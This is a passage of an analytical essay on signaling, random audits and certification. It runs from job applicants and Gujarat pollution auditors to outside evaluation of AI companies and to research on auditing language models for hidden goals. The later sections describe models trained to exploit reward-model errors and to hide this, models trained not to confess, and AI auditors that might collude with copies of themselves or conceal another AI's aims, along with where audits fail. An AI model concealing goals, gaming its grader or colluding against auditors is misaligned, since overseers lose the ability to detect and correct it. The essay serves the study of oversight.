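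Relying on reputation may be the best that employers can do. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, assume that applicants can report their quality truthfully, or understate it, at no cost, but that exaggerating has a cost, which is lower for people who are good at it. Lachmann and colleagues proposed a similar cost curve for animals. An impressive report may therefore come from a good worker or from a skilled exaggerator. If skill at exaggerating varies enough and is unrelated to skill at the job, the best hiring rule comes close to ignoring reports and relying on visible records such as qualifications and work history. Qian and Yu would still give some applicants with weaker records a second way in, through a demanding report.

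But records may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could see about workers, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Newcomers have no record on the website, and they sent about a fifth of the applications after ChatGPT came out.

Some institutions are trying to make signals difficult to fake again. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes how a leading conference in theoretical computer science is responding to papers whose authors may not understand them, now that AI can help solve important open problems. Every submission for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible and no AI-generated presenter, and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. An author who understands the proof can record this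 in an afternoon, but one who doesn't would first have to learn it. The main burden is checking the videos. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and watching a video for every one would take between 550 and 830 hours. Reviewers may skip the videos, but authors can't know whether anyone will watch theirs.

### Random audits instead of schooling

Employers could use the same uncertainty in Spence's market. Suppose they drop the schooling requirement and let applicants simply say whether they are able, but audit a random share *p* of those who say they are. An audit detects a fake with probability *d*. A faker who gets away with it gains 1, as before, while one who gets caught gains nothing and pays a fine *F*. The chance of getting caught is *pd*, so the expected gain from faking is

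(1 − *pd*) − *pdF* = 1 − *pd*(1 + *F*),

and faking does not pay when

*pd*(1 + *F*) ≥ 1.

With a fine of 9 and an audit that never misses a fake, employers need to check only one claim in ten, the same rate as for the bluffing sparrow. If the audit misses half of the fakes it checks, they need to check one in five. Without a fine, they must check every claim and catch every fake, because a faker who gets caught is no worse off than someone who never tried.

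The bill depends on the price of an audit. Suppose an audit costs 0.2, a fifth of what an applicant gains by passing as able. If the threat works, only able workers claim to be able, so the cost per able worker is 0.2 times the share of claims that employers audit:

| Fine | Chance that an audit catches a fake | Share of claims to audit | Audit bill per able worker | Price per audit at which the bill reaches 0.5 |
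|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 0.02 | 5 |
| 9 | 50% | 20% | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | No share is enough | – | – |

A numerical example illustrates Bostrom's argument. Schooling costs each able worker 0.5, so with a fine of 9 and a perfect audit, random checks would be cheaper even if each one cost five times what the job is worth to a faker.

Applicants' wealth limits how far employers can raise the fine in order to audit less. A fine of 99 would allow employers to check only one claim in a hundred, but a fine larger than an applicant can pay deters them no more than the largest fine they can pay. A fine may also have to cover some enforcement costs. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, find that the best fine should rise to reflect enforcement costs that grow with the number of offenders,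 but not fixed enforcement costs.

Audits can also fail honest people. Let *f* be the probability that an audit wrongly brands an able worker as a fake. That worker loses the job, worth 1, and pays the fine, so an honest claimant's expected loss is *pf*(1 + *F*). If employers audit just enough to deter faking, then *p*(1 + *F*) = 1/*d*, and the expected loss becomes

*f*/*d*.

The fine drops out of the formula because a larger fine means fewer audits but makes each mistake more harmful, and the two effects cancel out. If audits wrongly fail 5% of honest workers, the expected loss is 0.05 when audits catch every fake and 0.10 when they catch half. Adding the audit bills for a fine of 9 brings the totals to 0.07 and 0.14, still well below the 0.5 for schooling. An audit that catches half of all fakes would have to fail about 23% of honest workers to cost them as much as schooling.

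The average loss of 0.05 units is unevenly distributed. With a fine of 9 and audits that never miss a fake, one honest claimant in 200 loses 10 units and the rest lose nothing. Most people would rather lose 0.05 units for certain than take that risk, and some able workers might avoid it by not disclosing their ability. Smaller fines and more frequent audits would cost employers more but spread the harm more evenly.

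The most doubtful number in these examples is *d*, the chance of catching a fake. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a field experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers, which also scored higher than those of real students. If ordinary marking were the audit, *d* would be about 0.06. With a fine of 9, marking every script would then give *pd*(1 + *F*) = 0.6, and cheating would still be worthwhile unless the fine rose to about 16. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also cite evidence that software for detecting AI text can miss fewer fakes only by accusing more honest writers, so *d* and *f* rise together. Supervision can avoid this trade-off by making cheating harder. From March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants moved its exams from candidates' homes to test centres wherever it could.

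The formula also assumes that applicants know the chance of an audit and respond to it sensibly. The students in the Budapest experiment needed many rounds to learn their incentives, and most people apply for jobs much less often.

### Employers who cannot promise to check

A harder problem is that applicants may not believe the employer's threat to audit. If random audits stop all faking, every audit confirms that the applicant was honest, and the employer could save money by cancelling the next one. But if applicants expect the employer to cancel, they will start faking again.

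*Signaling versus Auditing* (Bester, Lang and Li, 2021) adds this problem to Spence's model. Workers choose how long to study, firms offer wages, and workers apply. A firm then decides whether to spend *k* on finding out how productive an applicant is. It cannot commit to an audit in advance. A less able worker who fails an audit has to take a job at the lower wage of 1 and loses a further *s* through the delay.

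Firms will pay for audits only if some of the applicants for the better-paid job really are less able. Let *m* be the share of these applicants who are able. A firm that hires without auditing can afford to pay the average product, 1 + *m*. A firm that audits hires only able workers, who produce 2, but it has to audit 1/*m* applicants for each one it hires, so it can afford 2 − *k*/*m*. Firms are willing to audit some applicants and not others only if the two wages are equal, which requires

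*k* = *m*(1 − *m*).

If an audit costs 0.09, the equation holds when *m* is 0.9. (It also holds when *m* is 0.1, but Bester and colleagues show that able workers could then do better by studying a little.) When *m* is 0.9, one applicant in ten is a less able worker hoping to avoid an audit. The wage is 1.9, so able workers give up 0.1 instead of the 0.5 that schooling would cost them. The less able applicants make auditing worthwhile, and fewer of them are needed as audits become cheaper.

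Faking and not faking must also be equally good for less able workers, or they would all make the same choice. If able workers make up less than 90% of the workforce, firms make the two options equally good by auditing a share 0.9/(0.9 + *s*) of applicants, where *s* is the loss from the delay. When *s* is 0.6, the share is 60%. This is the earlier rule for random audits with a gain of 0.9 and a fine of 0.6. Firms have to audit often because the lost time is a mild penalty.

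Schooling survives in two situations. One is when audits are expensive. Because *m*(1 − *m*) never exceeds 0.25, an audit that costs more than 0.25 is not worthwhile for any mix of applicants. Firms then audit no one, and able workers have to study, as in Spence's original model.

The other is when audits are cheap but nearly everyone is able, say 95% of workers. If all the able workers applied without schooling, an audit costing 0.09 would not be worth the money, and every less able worker could safely apply too. Some able workers therefore set themselves apart by studying for 0.2 years, at a cost of 0.1. Enough of them do so, about half the workforce, to lower the share of able workers among the remaining applicants to 90%, at which point firms are again willing to audit. Firms audit only the applicants for the lower of the two wages, because those who studied have already proved themselves.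 Less able workers have an expected income of 1.8 here, instead of 1.

So an employer can get rid of the last fakes only by committing to audit even when it expects to find nothing. A law might require this, or the employer might sign a contract that requires an outside firm to check a fixed share of claims. Applicants then need some way to verify the commitment.

### When silence counts as bad news

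Sometimes employers don't need to audit applicants, because applicants will volunteer the evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this happens when people can prove true claims but can't fake proof of false ones.

Suppose ten applicants have test scores of 1 through 10, and each can show the employer a certificate of their score at no cost. The employer pays each worker according to their score. If all of them stay silent, the employer can only assume the average, 5.5, so everyone with a score of 6 or more does better by showing their certificate. The average among the silent is now 3, which gives the applicants with 4 and 5 a reason to show theirs. That lowers the average to 2, so the applicant with 3 discloses, followed by the one with 2. Only the applicant with 1 has nothing to gain from showing a certificate, so the employer can infer that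 anyone who stays silent has the lowest score.

This reveals hidden quality without requiring years of study or a demand from the employer. It also strengthens Bostrom's proposal, since agents with good qualities would ask for an audit if it were cheap, and others would suspect that those that refused lacked such qualities.

The argument fails if proof costs something. Suppose showing a certificate costs as much as one more point on the test would add to an applicant's pay. The best applicants still show theirs, but the process stops with three people silent, who scored 1, 2 and 3. The employer pays each of them the average, 2. The applicant who scored 3 would gain only one point's pay by proving it, which is no more than the certificate costs.

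It also fails if applicants may have innocent reasons for silence. A newcomer to Freelancer.com can't show a work history, and an employer who sees none can't tell whether the applicant is new or has abandoned an account with bad reviews. Weak applicants can therefore hide among people who have no evidence to show. The employer also has to notice the silence, which is unlikely when dozens of applications arrive within minutes.

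Where the argument does work, it can hurt people who want to keep something private. If healthy applicants can easily prove their health, an applicant who refuses a medical test looks ill, whatever their reason for refusing. A right to stay silent then does little to protect them unless the law also stops other applicants from volunteering the information, or employers from acting on it.

### Agents that can be copied or renamed

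Two features of software agents change the arithmetic of audits. Identical copies make audits cheaper, and disposable identities make fines weaker.

An employer has to audit each human job applicant separately, but a single audit can cover 10,000 identical copies of an agent. An audit costing 200 units, 400 times what schooling costs an able worker in Spence's model, would cost only 0.02 units per copy. An auditor could therefore afford to examine an agent far more thoroughly than any employer examines an applicant.

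Copying can also make it riskier to cheat. Suppose that someone sends out 100 copies of an agent that all make the same false claim, and that catching one exposes the rest. If each copy faces a 1% chance of an audit that never misses a fake, the chance that at least one gets caught is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

With a fine of 1 for each copy, that is enough to make the whole scheme unprofitable. If the copies were unconnected, employers would need to audit half of them to get the same result with the same fine.

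This advantage has a limit, because a test that misses a fault in one copy will probably miss it in the others. If there is a 50% chance that the test cannot find this kind of fault at all, repeating it on 100 copies cannot raise the chance of detection above 50%. The receiver also has to know that the agent it is dealing with matches the one the auditor examined, since two agents that run on the same trained model may behave differently if they have different instructions, memories or tools.

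Fines become weaker because an agent with a bad record may be easy to abandon. A human applicant caught lying still has the same name, face and bank account, but the owner of a software agent can delete it and start again under a new name. In the formula, *F* is then only what the owner would lose by abandoning the agent. If the official fine is 9 but the agent has only 0.25 on deposit, the real fine is 0.25, and even with a perfect test the share of claims to audit rises from 10% to 80%. If the agent has nothing to lose, the share is 100%. This also harms honest newcomers, because others cannot tell them from cheats who have changed their names.

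One remedy is a larger deposit. If every agent had to deposit 9 units and lost them when caught, employers could go back to auditing one claim in ten. An honest agent would get the deposit back and lose only what the money could have earned meanwhile. At 5% a year that is 0.45 units, or less than 0.005 per claim for an agent that makes 100 claims a year. The cost per claim is much higher for an agent that makes only a few, and an honest agent whose owner cannot spare 9 units is excluded, which is also a fault of costly display.

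The other remedy is to fine the owner, who usually has more to lose and cannot change identity as easily. A fine is also more likely to affect an owner than an agent, which may not care about money or its own survival. This remedy requires someone to keep a reliable record of who owns which agent, and to stop owners from hiding behind companies that have no assets.

### What each side pays, and who does the checking

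In Spence's model, an able worker spends about 0.5 on schooling to be believed. Replacing schooling with a reasonably accurate audit and a fine of 9 would reduce that cost to around 0.1, including the risk of being fined by mistake. A faker would have to spend at least 1 on schooling or, under the audit, face an expected penalty that cancels out the gain from an undetected lie. Both workers can now produce a tailored cover letter with almost no effort.

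An employer can usually check a degree just by messaging the university, which has already spent years testing the student. The university has some reason to be strict, because employers will stop trusting its degrees if it passes everyone, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because students pay fees.

An employer that tests applicants for its own vacancies has no motive to deceive itself about the result, though it may be tempted to skip the test. But if it keeps the fine, it gains by failing honest applicants, who can't easily prove that the test was wrong. The fine should therefore go to someone who has no say in the result.

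## Factory auditors in Gujarat and auditors of AI companies

Bostrom's auditing firms would work for clients who want others to believe them, unlike an employer, which tests applicants for itself. An auditing firm may therefore earn more by pleasing a client than by reporting accurately. This conflict of interest is common, since companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists removed the conflict for about half of the factories.

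### The audit market in Gujarat

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 a court order had required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false readings.

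Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors must therefore have been skipping some readings, and an honest competitor could not match their prices.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

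- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

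Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats, apparently because auditors had invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

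Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings met the limits, but only 56% of the repeat readings did, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the reformed system, this figure fell to about 5%. The old system was close to a pooling equilibrium, in which clean and dirty plants sent the regulator much the same report. The regulator's staff gave these reports little more than a formal review.

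Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. The reform therefore changed what existing auditors reported, and did not only attract honest ones.

### Cleaner plants and an untested recipe

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

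The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The size of the average effect is less certain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme values were real.

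The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and when it began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since something else might have changed at the same time.

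The bonus was also too small to explain the auditors' honesty by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the highest pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. Auditors probably also feared losing future work. The repeat visits were random audits of the auditors and deterred lying for the same reason that random checks deter job applicants from faking.

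The parts of the reform probably depended on one another. If nobody had checked their work, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing figures. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors too little money to do the job.

The reform cost about 1,300 dollars per plant, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimated its benefits at 7,300 dollars. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. Two years of data cannot show whether audits stay honest under such a system, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

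### Honest certifiers who reveal too little

In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier who never lies may still tell buyers nothing. In the model, a single certifier can test products perfectly. It sets one fee, announces what it will disclose about sellers who pay, and keeps its word.

Suppose half of all sellers have a product worth 100 dollars to buyers and the other half have one worth 20. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worth 20. If the certifier publishes each product's true value, only sellers of the better product will pay for a certificate, up to 80 dollars each. The certifier can therefore earn an average of up to 40 dollars per seller in the market.

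Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers will pay 60 dollars, the average value, for a certified product, so every seller is willing to spend up to 40 dollars on a certificate. The certifier again takes 40 dollars per seller, but it no longer has to test anything. If a test costs 5 dollars, the certifier saves 2.50 dollars per seller by revealing nothing.

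With three grades of product, a certifier can earn more by revealing nothing, even when testing is free. Suppose a third of sellers have products worth 100 dollars, a third 60 and a third 20. A certifier that publishes true values can charge 80 dollars and serve only the best sellers, or charge 40 and serve the best two groups. Either way it earns about 27 dollars per seller. If it sells a certificate that reveals nothing, all sellers buy one and it earns 40 dollars per seller.

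The sellers would be better off without the certifier. They would still sell at the average price of 60 dollars, but would keep the 40 they now pay the certifier. Each of them pays because a seller without a certificate would look like one of the worst. The previous section's applicants disclosed their test scores for a similar reason, but they showed employers the actual scores.

Lizzeri's result depends on the certifier having no rivals, and competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure. A monopoly certifier has a reason to reject products that are worth less than nothing to buyers, but it need not rank the rest. Competition improves audits only if the people who rely on them can recognise a good one. In Gujarat, it made reports worse because the regulator could not tell which auditors were lying and plants preferred the lenient ones.

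### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies also publish statements about themselves that are true but not very informative. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.1. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement with the confidential version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible. One of its indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

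Outsiders learned of the difference from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that had read both versions. METR was also running a larger investigation into how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from August to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of its access. METR could see test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic kept some topics out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of data it considered too sensitive.

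METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view on this changed several times as it received more information.

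Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It had submitted about 100 pages. METR told the public they would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

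Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap", and so increase the risks that worried METR.

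This argument has some force, because a secret method of speeding up AI research is more dangerous the better it works. But the same evidence would help outsiders judge the danger, and Anthropic gains commercially from hiding that evidence whether or not the danger is real.

The headline finding was also a weak test of METR's independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about accelerating progress since September, and a company about to sell shares might not mind a report that its products were improving quickly. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's own risk reports are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) said that one report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought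 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR the deeper access after the May criticism, whereas a Gujarati plant might have looked for a more lenient auditor.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

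Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should be experts, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. At the highest level, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

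These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the acceleration report, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak.

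Compared with Gujarat, METR's arrangement goes furthest on pay:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Who can repeat the work | Nobody did so routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Few outsiders, because of redactions |
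| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Anthropic |

METR accepts no payment from AI companies, and in August 2026 it announced about 71 million dollars in new funding commitments. But Anthropic gives METR free use of its models, and METR could not do this kind of work without access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

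Gujarat's experience suggests that who chooses the auditor deserves more attention than whether auditors are friendly with the companies they audit. The same audit firms reported differently when plants could no longer choose them, though the other reforms may have contributed. A public body could assign evaluators to AI companies from an approved list and pay them from a levy on the industry. The assignments would need to last longer than Gujarat's single year, since an evaluator takes time to learn how a company works, and there may be few qualified teams.

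Adding evaluators would create more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. One compromise is to let a second evaluator or a government body read the full report in confidence and tell the public whether the unpublished evidence supports METR's conclusions. The writer Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi cites, has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

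### When the auditor is a copy

Several of Gujarat's remedies would need changes if one AI system audited another. Random assignment would achieve nothing if every available auditor were a copy of the same model, so the lottery would have to draw on models from different developers. Money may also not influence an AI auditor, in which case paying it from a central fund would not make it independent. Its conduct depends more on who controls its training, instructions and replacement, so the owner of the audited system should control none of them.

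Repeat inspections would be much cheaper, but a copy of the first auditor makes a poor second opinion. If the first auditor misses 20% of faults, a second with unrelated weaknesses would miss 20% of those, leaving 4% undiscovered. An exact copy working from the same evidence would probably miss the same faults, leaving 20%. Related models, such as those trained on much the same data, would fall somewhere in between. If a related model missed 60% of what the first auditor missed, 12% of faults would escape both.

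Copies might also protect one another, since a copy of a system with a harmful aim may share that aim and choose not to report it. The two would not need to exchange messages, because each could work out what the other was likely to do. Gujarat's regulator had a partial safeguard against collusion, because the colleges that repeated the readings belonged to a separate class of auditor and could not compete for the same plants. The equivalent for AI audits is a second auditor trained by a different developer on different data.

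Duflo and colleagues mention a remedy from economic theory that may suit AI auditors better than human ones. David Rahman proposed that an employer who wants to keep a monitor honest should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. Engineers could plant known faults in a system and ask an AI auditor to inspect it thousands of times, erasing its memory after each attempt. They could then measure its error rate directly and reward accuracy. The test would fail if the auditor could distinguish planted faults from real ones, or if it reported ordinary bugs but concealed the motives of a related AI, which are harder to plant or inspect.

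AI auditors could also weaken the companies' case for secrecy. The parties could delete an AI auditor once it had delivered its findings, whereas a human evaluator would remember any trade secrets. Anthropic could then show AI auditors from several developers the evidence it redacted, and the public would learn whether they agreed. Everyone would need proof that the right program had run and that nobody had kept a copy. They would also have to agree on the questions in advance, because a one-word verdict could be as uninformative as a certificate that every seller can buy.

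### What an independent audit costs

Under the old system, a clean plant in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees for its audit, and a dirty one could buy the same result for a similar price. After the reform, it was expensive for the dirtiest plants to pass as clean, because they had to reduce their pollution or risk closure. The reform cost about 1,300 dollars per plant, including spending on pollution reduction. Repeat readings and accuracy bonuses kept the auditors honest, although nobody routinely checked the colleges.

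For an honest AI company, the main burdens are staff time and the risk of leaks. A dishonest company would have to deceive evaluators across many internal records and interviews, but if they caught it, the main penalty under the current voluntary arrangements would be bad publicity. METR's investigation took roughly half a year of one person's work, a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. METR has its reputation to protect and takes no fee, but Anthropic decides whether METR can come back.

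## Searching a language model for a hidden goal

An auditor with no reason to lie is useful only if it can detect the quality in question. Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke and wastewater, but an agent choosing an ally mainly needs to know what the other agent wants. Bostrom's auditors would find out by inspecting the agent directly. This is impossible with a human job applicant, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are far easier to examine. A developer can copy a model, question the copies thousands of times, search the text it learned from and record every number it computes. Researchers have been testing whether this is enough to find a goal that a model conceals.

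### A model trained to please its grader

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. The goal concerned reward models, programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that get high grades. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping its users.

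*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its goal. The model first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on preferences from the list that this training had left out. This suggests that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high grades, not just 47 separate habits.

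The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to expose the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts.

The task was easier than usual because the training data included the invented Oxford documents, so anyone who thought to search for "reward model" could find a written description of the goal. In later audits of the same model by AI agents, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the agents find it almost immediately when they could search only the early training data. With all the training data, the agents did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected a bad goal to come from.

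### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model and four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from example conversations. All four were then trained not to confess, and this training was more effective for one model in each pair.

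The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools, with these results for some of them:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
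| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor's tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI to produce a wide range of prompts. One of them exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, which the auditor rarely found through ordinary chat. When the model had to write a user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

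Success depended as much on how a model had learned its behaviour as on the tool used. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and been trained more strictly not to confess, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a real hidden goal would resemble.

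Some tools also produced false leads. When a tool pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. But the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, because all 56 models were hiding something and a successful run could include nine wrong guesses.

That missing number matters a lot to anyone relying on an audit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful hidden goal, and that an audit catches 58% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 58 harmful models and 45 harmless ones. Among the 897 that pass, 42 have the hidden goal, so a pass cuts the risk from 10% to 4.7%. If the audit catches only 22%, the risk after a pass is 8.4%, and two-thirds of the models it flags are harmless. An agent might accept these risks in a partner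 for a single deal, but probably not for a permanent alliance.

### Turning internal activity into text

In AuditBench, looking inside the models helped less than asking varied questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a newer method, which translates a model's internal activity into English. At each point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The researchers start with two copies of the model. They train one to turn an activation *h* into a written explanation, and the other to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. If the reconstruction is *ĥ* and the average activation is *h̄*, the score is

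1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers reached 0.6 to 0.8. An explanation with no information about the activation would score close to 0, so the training favours informative explanations.

With this translator, an AI auditor could find the secret goal of Marks and colleagues' model without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read the translator's explanations, which described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text detected the preference for chocolate but not the reason for it. The translator helped auditors connect odd behaviours to a motive, which a potential ally would want to know,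 but did not help them find significantly more of these behaviours.

The explanations also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these rarer. One explanation named a particular Korean chronicle when the model was reading about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs at several nearby points in the text is more likely to be true. But the researchers worked out these rules by comparing explanations with the text the model was reading, and they have no similar way to check a statement about what the model believes.

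The result also depended on which stage of the model's processing they examined. A translator trained on a later stage produced text that mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor who did not already know the goal might have chosen that stage and missed it.

### Goals that nobody planted

Planted goals are good practice for auditors because the researchers know the right answer, but they may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a goal that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) helps an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing the neurons of a retrained model with those of the original. This works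 best when little else has changed between the two versions, and ordinary training changes a great deal at once.

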